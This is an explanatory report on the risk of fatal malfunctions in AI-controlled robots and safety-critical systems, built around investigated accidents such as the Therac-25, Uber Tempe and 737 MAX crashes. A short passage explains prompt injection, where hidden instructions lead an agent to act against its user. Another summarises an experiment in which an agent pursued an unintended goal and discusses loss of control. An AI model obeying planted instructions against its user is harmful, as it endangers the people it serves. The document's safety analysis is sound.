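# The Risk of Fatal Malfunctions in AI-Controlled Robots and Safety-Critical Systems

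## What a catastrophic malfunction is and how its risk is expressed

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly kill or seriously injure people, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes, surgical robots and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. For most of their history, these systems relied on machinery, ordinary software and human attention. Artificial intelligence now controls driverless taxis and robots in factories and warehouses, and it is starting to be used in medicine, power grids and weapons.

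A malfunction is harmful behaviour that a system's designers and operators did not intend. A fatal failure is a malfunction that kills at least one person, and a catastrophic malfunction is one that kills many people in a single event. Regulators and forecasters disagree widely about how many deaths count as "many".

### Three degrees of automation

Machines labelled "AI" fail in different ways, depending largely on how much they rely on learning. In fixed-rule software, programmers write every instruction, so an engineer can, at least in principle, trace a wrong output to a line of code or a badly written requirement.

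Other systems have a learned component inside a conventional design. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on specifying requirements for machine-learning systems, uses automated braking as its example. A machine-learning model detects pedestrians from sensor data, and a controller with fixed logic applies the brakes when the model detects one within a set safety threshold. Even if the controller works perfectly, the car can still hit someone, because the model may miss people who are an unusual size, wear unusual clothing, or are in poor light or bad weather.

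In the furthest step, a learned model chooses the actions. It may, for example, take in camera images and a spoken instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists robot models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA alongside chatbots as types of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many different tasks. It warns that when AI acts on its own, people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. Real machines often mix these designs. Engineers may, for instance, add fixed-rule checks to a learned driving model.

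Much of the accident history of automation concerns fixed-rule software, which was in service for decades before learned models controlled anything dangerous. That history still informs judgements about the newer systems, because software accidents tend to start in the design and in the way the parts interact. Engineers can measure how fast valves or bearings wear out by running many of them until some break, but software does not wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. The paper mainly criticizes failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the parts one by one and work out what happens if each breaks. A system can kill even when every part meets its specification,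 and this method will not show why. It has the same limits when applied to machine learning, and some further ones.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks to earlier disasters for lessons about AI, finds that operating systems, databases and distributed computing systems also behaved as a whole in ways that surprised people who understood their components. According to the paper, treating machine learning as entirely new has led developers to widely abandon requirements engineering, the practice of setting out what a system must do and under which conditions.

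The record of older accidents is a fair guide to how designs and organisations let accidents happen, but it cannot supply a failure rate for learned models. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of failure that learned components introduce, in which the model reasons wrongly, often because conditions in use differ from its training data. Traditional safety assessment starts from design documents or code, and neither contains the behaviour that a model has learned from data. Bengio and colleagues note that even the developers of general-purpose models often cannot explain a model's behaviour or demonstrate that a particular failure will not occur.

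### Malfunction, misuse, attack and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Malfunctions include both unreliability, such as false information, faulty code or bad medical advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The researchers analyse the two separately because an unreliable system can do harm without undermining anyone's oversight. A car that misses a pedestrian is unreliable, and we can infer little about loss of control from such failures. The researchers don't cover specialised systems such as a braking detector, but the same categories apply to them.

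Some injuries are hard to classify as misuse or malfunction. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, factory owners and machine designers both blamed injuries on misuse by workers. In this report, misuse requires intent to harm. Neither a worker who reaches past a guard to clear a jam nor the machine's designer intends harm, so the injury counts as a malfunction of the whole system, including its procedures. This matters for AI because designers can leave the hard decisions to an operator and then blame a bad outcome on the operator's failure to follow instructions. A person who must watch an automated car for hours and take over within a second or two is in that position.

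Prompt injection is a grey area between cyberattack and malfunction. An attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an AI agent that reads the text acts on them against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues class this as a deliberate attack. But suppose a delivery robot reads a sign and steers into a crowd. The deaths would count under cyberattack if a saboteur wrote the sign, and under malfunction if it was an innocent advertisement. The robot's weakness is the same in both cases, so counting only malfunctions understates how much harm that weakness can do.

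Malfunctions are hardest to distinguish from cases where an AI pursues goals of its own. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This was a malfunction because it came from a gap in the training data and nobody lost the ability to stop the agent, even though the agent could be said to have acquired a goal nobody gave it. Loss of control would require the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity.

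### Frequency, severity and exposure

Risk combines how often something happens with how bad it is. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, such as expected deaths a year. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of AI agents this way, using the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the expected severity when it does. The paper leaves this safety score out of its overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could otherwise get a fairly high average.

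A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the failures occurred, measured in miles, hours, operations or robot-years. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. It applies only to the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and tasks for which the system is approved. For example, a rate measured on dry city streets can't be used to estimate the rate on an icy motorway.

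Two further measures are individual risk, which is one exposed person's yearly chance of being killed, and societal risk, which is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Two invented systems show how average individual risk can be the same while societal risk differs. A fleet of delivery robots has ten accidents a year, each of which kills one person. A controller for chemical plants causes an average of one accident a century, which kills 1,000 people. Each system runs for 10 million hours a year, and a million people live or work within its reach.

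| Measure | Delivery robots | Plant controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents a year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Deaths in each accident | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Failure rate (fatal failures per hour) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Individual risk (averaged, per year) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Societal risk (accidents a year killing at least 100) | 0 | 0.01 |

The robots and the plant controllers are expected to cause the same number of deaths, even though the controllers fail a thousand times less often. The controllers' failure rate equals the aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Someone choosing where to live would have no reason to prefer either system, but a government might well prefer the robots, because only the plant controllers can overwhelm its hospitals in an afternoon.

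A safety record is also more informative for the robots than for the plant. Over ten years the robots would kill about 100 people, enough for a decent estimate of their failure rate. If the plant accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of a decade without any is e<sup>-0.1</sup>, or about 90%. A controller ten times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance of a decade without accidents, so such a record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

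The zero for robots in the last row also depends on the assumption that robots fail one at a time. In a correlated failure, which engineers also call a common-cause failure, many machines or backup channels fail at once from one shared cause. If a faulty update reached every robot on the same morning, deaths that would otherwise occur one at a time could occur together in one disaster. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, though evidence of this from deployed systems is still limited.

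### Where catastrophe begins

In aviation, "catastrophic" is a legal category. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades the failure conditions of large aeroplanes by their effects. A major failure condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may injure people. A hazardous one may kill a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic one would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

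The grade determines how rare the failure must be. A hazardous condition may occur at most a few times in the combined service life of all aeroplanes of a type. For a catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must show that it is not expected to occur even once in that combined life, and that no single failure can cause it. While the FAA was drafting the rule, Canada's regulator asked it to treat any death as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and consistency with European guidance. It also rejected industry requests to count only harm to the aircraft's occupants, so the assessment includes harm to people on the ground.

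Surveys use the word, or near-equivalents such as "major harm event", differently, to define an event whose probability people estimate. The threshold for that event varies enormously. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), Forecasting Research asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, and a companion question raises it to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, gives more than a million deaths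 or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. MIT's summary of that survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

Nearly all of these thresholds can be met by either deaths or financial damage, and dividing one figure by the other shows that the two are only loosely equivalent.

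| Threshold | Deaths | Alternative in damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research, smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, lower question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Forecasting Research, global catastrophe | 10% of people alive | none | – |

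The 50-death and million-death definitions use the same monetary threshold, $100 billion, although their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. A lethal accident will usually meet the 50-death definition through its deaths. Under the million-death definition, a financial collapse that kills nobody can qualify far more easily than an accident, so a high probability of such a "catastrophe" is little evidence of a high risk of fatal malfunctions. Judged by deaths alone, the crash of one full airliner would pass the thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths but none of the others.

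The sources also cover different kinds of event. The two Metaculus questions require a malfunction. Forecasting Research's smaller event also includes cyberattacks and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and the survey of 272 experts covers 24 risks, including fraud and inequality. A probability from any of these sources should be reported with its threshold and the causes it includes.

### The pace of progress and the kinds of evidence

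All these measures describe a system at one time, but AI systems keep changing. Progress is gradual when capability rises in line with earlier trends, and abrupt when it rises in one step by as much as many years of the earlier trend. The difference affects safety partly because abrupt progress leaves people less time to learn from warning events, which are smaller accidents that reveal a fault before it causes a larger one, and to repair the fault.

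Accident investigations can establish how a particular malfunction led to a death, but they cannot provide a rate because nobody investigates the journeys on which nothing happened. Injury records from factories, hospitals and public places show how many people robots have killed or hurt so far, but often lack the exposure data needed to turn that count into a rate. Driving statistics include exposure, measured in driverless miles, which are miles with no human driver in the vehicle (the robotaxi company Waymo calls them rider-only miles). These statistics can show whether a driverless fleet crashes less often than human drivers do on comparable roads.

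Researchers use controlled experiments to measure how often AI agents and robots fail, before anyone's life depends on the result. Engineers use reliability theory to work out how much failure-free operation they need before they can call fatal failures rare. For accidents that have never happened, risk analysts estimate the chance of each step that would lead to one and combine the estimates. Their figures can support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Comparisons with aircraft, nuclear power and other technologies can show what "safe enough" has meant in practice.

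Forecasts and expert surveys show what informed people expect where counts are missing. They extend furthest into the future but rest on the least data. The history of AI progress helps show how long the other evidence stays valid, since a safety record describes only the systems that produced it, and their successors may behave differently.

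## What accident investigations have found

Investigators have examined five cases in unusual detail: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns, the 2003 North American blackout, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The Uber car used machine learning to perceive its surroundings, while the other four systems ran on fixed-rule software.

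### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a cancer radiation machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six patients at four hospitals between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

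The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the tumour. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a target, and a filter evened out and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, it placed only a mirror there to help staff line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger with such a machine is that the strong beam will fire with the wrong equipment in front of it. Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

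Three small switches sensed the turntable's position, and ion chambers measured the dose. The software compared these readings with the prescription and, if its checks passed, turned on the beam when the operator pressed a key. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electron within the eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable, but the part that set the beam had already stopped checking for changes. The screen showed that the beam was ready. The patient was prescribed 180 rads and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, based on later simulations.

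The operator had almost no sign of this. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The radiation had overloaded the ion chambers, so the console showed a dose far too low, along with the unexplained message "Malfunction 54". The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and a single key restarted it, so she pressed the key. The man died five months later. In April, a second patient at the clinic received an overdose from the same fault and died from it within three weeks.

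A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass through the set-up routine, so on every 256th pass the counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with only the mirror in its path. The patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 and died of related complications.

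AECL had assumed that software would not fail once it had been used extensively. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, without justification. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the design and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima, where an earlier patient had suffered strange burns in 1985, later gave this claim as one reason they had not suspected the machine. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault that caused the overdoses at Tyler, but there it only blew fuses because hardware interlocks kept the beam off.

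### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and fixed-rule software sorts the tracks into types of aircraft and missile. Operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends out a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer. The software classified one jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

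The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators had 60 seconds to judge the approaching Tornado, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the jet and found that the operators had followed procedures and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

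The Defense Science Board found that the whole identification system, not just the transponder, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars whose data might have corrected a mistake, and some had little contact with their own headquarters.

The Army had set up Patriot on the false assumption that it would face heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation is deadly. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly jets by mistake. That is about one for every 20,000 sorties, but almost a fifth of the eleven targets in that account. When nearly everything in view is harmless, even rare misclassifications can make up a large share of the targets fired on.

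According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode. The automatic system had stopped at least eight of the nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. In a heavier attack, the ban could let a missile through because a human check takes seconds.

### The blackout of August 2003

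On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in the Ohio network of a utility called FirstEnergy. Sensors at its substations and power plants reported voltages, power flows and switch positions. Fixed-rule software in the control room compared these readings with safe limits and raised alarms, but only people could decide to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

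According to the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while handling an event, and new data piled up behind it. The system had no alarm to report this failure. When the main server failed at 14:41, the system moved its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a correlated failure, because the backup inherited the main server's fault. Automatic pages alerted computer staff, who restarted the main server. By 15:08 it seemed to be running normally, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not ask the operators about them.

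Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators' screens were slow, and their paper charts kept scrolling but showed flat lines. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line fault, but an operator dismissed the call as wrong or irrelevant. The regional coordinator's analysis tool was also unavailable for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had switched off its automatic trigger during a repair and forgotten to switch it back on. The uncontrolled cascade began at about 16:06, nearly two hours after the last valid alarm.

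The operators had assumed that no alarms meant no problems. They had the time and authority to act but did not know they needed to. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The alarm program had failed before, though FirstEnergy said it had never failed in this way.

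The software fault in the August 2003 blackout was in a system of four million lines of code, as The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported, but the official report put most of the blame on poor communication, training and tree-trimming. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, does not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause at all and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations.

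Deaths from a blackout are harder to trace than deaths in a crash. Researchers compare the number of people who died with the number expected for the time of year, and call the difference excess deaths. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites an estimate of about 90 excess deaths in New York City, a rise of 28%. Accidental deaths there rose by about 122% and other deaths by 25%, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Possible reasons include slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and frail people climbing stairs because the lifts had stopped.

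Such estimates can be very uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, with a 95% interval from -35 to 330. Spain had officially confirmed seven deaths. If the New York figure is about right, the 2003 blackout killed more than 50 people, enough to meet the previous section's lowest threshold for a major event. No method can determine how many of them would have lived if the alarms had worked.

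### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system. The system used lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar and cameras to detect objects, classified each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. On mapped routes it controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes, and one operator sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary.

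The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car detected the woman early enough to stop. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. At that speed, the hardest braking that Uber allowed would have stopped the car in about 28 metres.

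But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded the record of her movement with each switch. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It was also not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk unless it could continuously identify and track them as pedestrians.

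The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of that delay, a crash was unavoidable, and in that situation the system was designed only to slow the car gently and sound a warning, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. When the system predicted the collision, the car had about 22 metres left and needed about 21 to stop, based on the police estimate of the tyres' grip on the road. That left almost no time for the brakes to take hold, but braking immediately would still have softened the impact.

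Uber had assumed the operator would be watching. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

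The learned perception system produced the unstable labels in this accident, but they were deadly in large part because people had made ordinary engineering choices to discard the movement record, hold back the brakes and rely on one operator. Uber later changed all three braking and tracking rules described here, and made the Volvo system available while Uber's own system was driving.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

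A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing compensated with fixed-rule software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The aeroplane had two vanes that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they let go if the reading was still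 high. Although MCAS was meant to make small corrections, its repeated movements could put the aeroplane into a dive.

On the Lion Air aircraft, a badly calibrated replacement vane read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report (2019), described many distractions in the cockpit, including a stall warning that shook the captain's control column and speed and altitude displays that disagreed. The flight manuals did not mention MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the vanes did not work on most of the fleet because Boeing had tied it to an optional display. During the flight, which lasted about eleven minutes, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly.

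By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had told pilots to cut the electric power to the stabiliser if this happened. The crew cut it after a vane suddenly began to read about 75 degrees. But the stabiliser was already far out of position and the aeroplane was very fast, so they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's actions, especially the high speed.

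Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement in about four seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its 2020 report on the aircraft that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless classed such a failure in normal flight as "major". The FAA's ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots allowed the design to depend on one vane.

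### What the accidents have in common

In each case, a safeguard was missing, was unreliable, or failed along with the system it protected. AECL removed the hardware interlocks, Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and Boeing left the second angle-of-attack vane unused. FirstEnergy had a backup server, but it ran the same stalled program. Patriot crews could check the radar classification against a coded identification signal, but that check was known to be unreliable.

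The systems also met conditions that their designers had not allowed for, most of them ordinary. Experienced Therac-25 operators corrected typing mistakes quickly, and pedestrians cross roads where there is no crosswalk. Uber's operators had reported seeing pedestrians do this on the Tempe route, which its cars had travelled about 50,000 times. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that left something out, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. MCAS, for example, did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were faulty.

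Nearly all the accidents came after warning events, but warnings can prevent later accidents only if someone collects them, believes them and has the power to stop the machine. The Therac-25 burned a patient in Georgia, and the hospital could not get the manufacturer to take the possibility of an overdose seriously. Five more patients were injured after that. Patriot's identification system had already failed in exercises. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

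Perhaps the most important mechanism is human takeover. All five designs relied on a person to catch what the machine got wrong.

| Accident | What the person could see | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | An unexplained code and a false low dose | None: the overdose took less than a second |
| Patriot, Tornado | An icon for an incoming missile | About 60 seconds |
| Blackout | No alarms, but several puzzling phone calls | About an hour after the first of the three lines failed |
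| Uber | The road ahead, with no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | Up to 5.6 seconds after the radar detected the woman |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air | A stall warning and conflicting displays | About 4 seconds, by Boeing's assumption |

More time would not always have been enough. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour but did not use it, because their screens showed nothing to worry about. The Tyler operator had a misleading reading, and the Lion Air pilots had so many warnings that it was hard to find the one fault causing them. To take over, a person has to be paying attention, know that something is wrong, understand what it is and still have a control that works. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had identified the problem but no longer had a working control.

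Automation makes it harder to stay attentive. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the easy work and leave people to handle emergencies, with little practice. She also cited experiments in which even motivated people could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. The Uber operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes. She chose to look at her phone, and other operators may well have resisted doing so, but a company that assigns this task to hundreds of people should expect some of them to lose focus. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It faulted Uber for doing too little to address this complacency.

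People do sometimes recover from a malfunction. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aeroplane. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report did not mention the stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches, so the next crew took off without knowing that cutting the power had worked.

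### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. When a system has both properties, small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare.

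Perrow did not think the usual remedies would work. Backups add parts, which creates more ways for parts to interact. Better management has to meet contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

A group at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that, on this theory, should have had many more accidents than they did. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes life on US aircraft carriers. In routine work the crew followed a strict hierarchy, but when flying became intense, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant skill, and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt operations. Crew members deliberately checked each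 other's work. Carriers thus seemed to combine central control with local freedom by switching between them.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, and three colleagues argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety. MCAS, for example, was unsafe even though it reliably did what its specification required. A Therac-20 that kept blowing fuses was unreliable but safe. They consider Perrow too pessimistic because engineers can remove a hazard or simplify the design as well as add backups. They consider the Berkeley group too optimistic because it chose organisations whose technology changed slowly and whose work left some slack, such as an aircraft carrier, which can send a pilot round for another landing. Leveson would write down what must never happen, such as a strong beam with the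 turntable in the wrong place, and make sure that the software, operators, company and regulator each help to prevent it.

The five cases give Perrow some support. The Therac-25's faults appeared only when several parts of a program ran in a particular order, and an operator could not have guessed at them. In the blackout, the automatic switch to a backup transferred the fault to the backup. Uber's trouble with the Volvo brakes supports him more strongly, because the extra safeguard created a new interaction and the company responded by removing the safeguard. But Perrow also held that most accidents have simpler causes, and the Uber and Boeing crashes look like that more common kind, since a distracted operator and a bad sensor are unsurprising problems. The grid became tightly coupled only in the final minutes, when the failure spread too fast for anyone to control. For most of the afternoon,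 there was still time to cut off some customers.

High-reliability research best explains why accidents recurred. After the second Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. AECL had told hospitals for months that an overdose was impossible. A company with the habits of an aircraft carrier's deck crew would probably have found the fault sooner. Those habits help less when the organisation follows a bad rule correctly, as the Patriot crew did by Central Command's account, or when the instruments don't show the problem.

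Leveson's approach fits every case, which should make us slightly suspicious, because after any accident it is possible to name a rule that nobody enforced. A better test is whether someone could have named the rule beforehand, as happened with the Therac-25. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November. AECL agreed to add it only after the January 1987 overdose, in which the turntable was in the wrong position.

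On balance, the evidence favours Leveson's view of these accidents. Each had a practical remedy short of abandoning the technology, and in most of them somebody knew about the weakness in advance. This does not refute Perrow, because his claim is about many complex systems over many years, and new fatal faults could keep appearing even if every known one were fixed.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

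Accident reports seldom include how much the machines were used, which is needed to calculate an accident rate. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and the one at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first known overdose, but Leveson and Turner give no patient total for all eleven. A rough rate can be calculated for Uber, whose cars had travelled the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or at most some 560,000 miles, with one death. With only one death, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 100,000 miles to one in 22 million (a 95% interval, if deaths occur independently and at a constant rate). Even that range is misleading, because the route was selected because someone died on it. A fair estimate of crash rates has to start from a fleet's whole mileage, with no selection by outcome.

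The same selection affects the list of causes. All five accidents involved a weak or missing safeguard, but we do not know how many machines with equally weak safeguards ran for decades without hurting anyone. To measure how much relying on a single sensor adds to the risk, researchers would need accident counts and hours of use for systems with one sensor and for systems with more. Case reports provide only part of this data.

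Rescues are also missing from accident records. If the second Lion Air crew had also regained control, the first crew's flight might have been recorded only as an incomplete note in a maintenance log. Because the aeroplane crashed the next day, investigators learned how the first crew and an off-duty pilot had saved it on the previous flight.

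## Deaths and injuries from robots at work, in surgery and in public

Injury records aim to include every death or injury of a given kind, while accident investigations tend to cover only the famous ones. Dividing the number of recorded cases by the number of machines in use can give a rate. Most of the machines in these records are factory arms that repeat a programmed movement, so the rates mainly describe machines that run fixed-rule software.

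### Deaths among workers

The fullest US count of robot-related deaths at work comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to record every fatal injury at work. Officials compile the census from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. They usually confirm each case with at least two documents, and write a short account of what happened.

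The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the accounts for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to check that a robot was involved. Layne counted a death if a robot arm knocked someone into another machine or if a worker fell while repairing a robot, but not if the account mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job.

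This left 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths (83%) and mobile ones for the other seven. At least 24 deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. The accounts describe the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The maintenance figure makes sense given how factories use these machines. A traditional robot arm works inside a cage, so people get close to it mostly when something has gone wrong. If they don't cut the power and lock it off first, the arm may start again as soon as they fix the problem. Mobile robots can kill in the same way. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) describes how a worker at a bottled-water plant in Washington State reached under the forks of a laser-guided forklift in December 2015 to remove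 a strip of plastic. The forklift started moving again and crushed the worker. Such deaths count as malfunctions even if the machine operated exactly as programmed.

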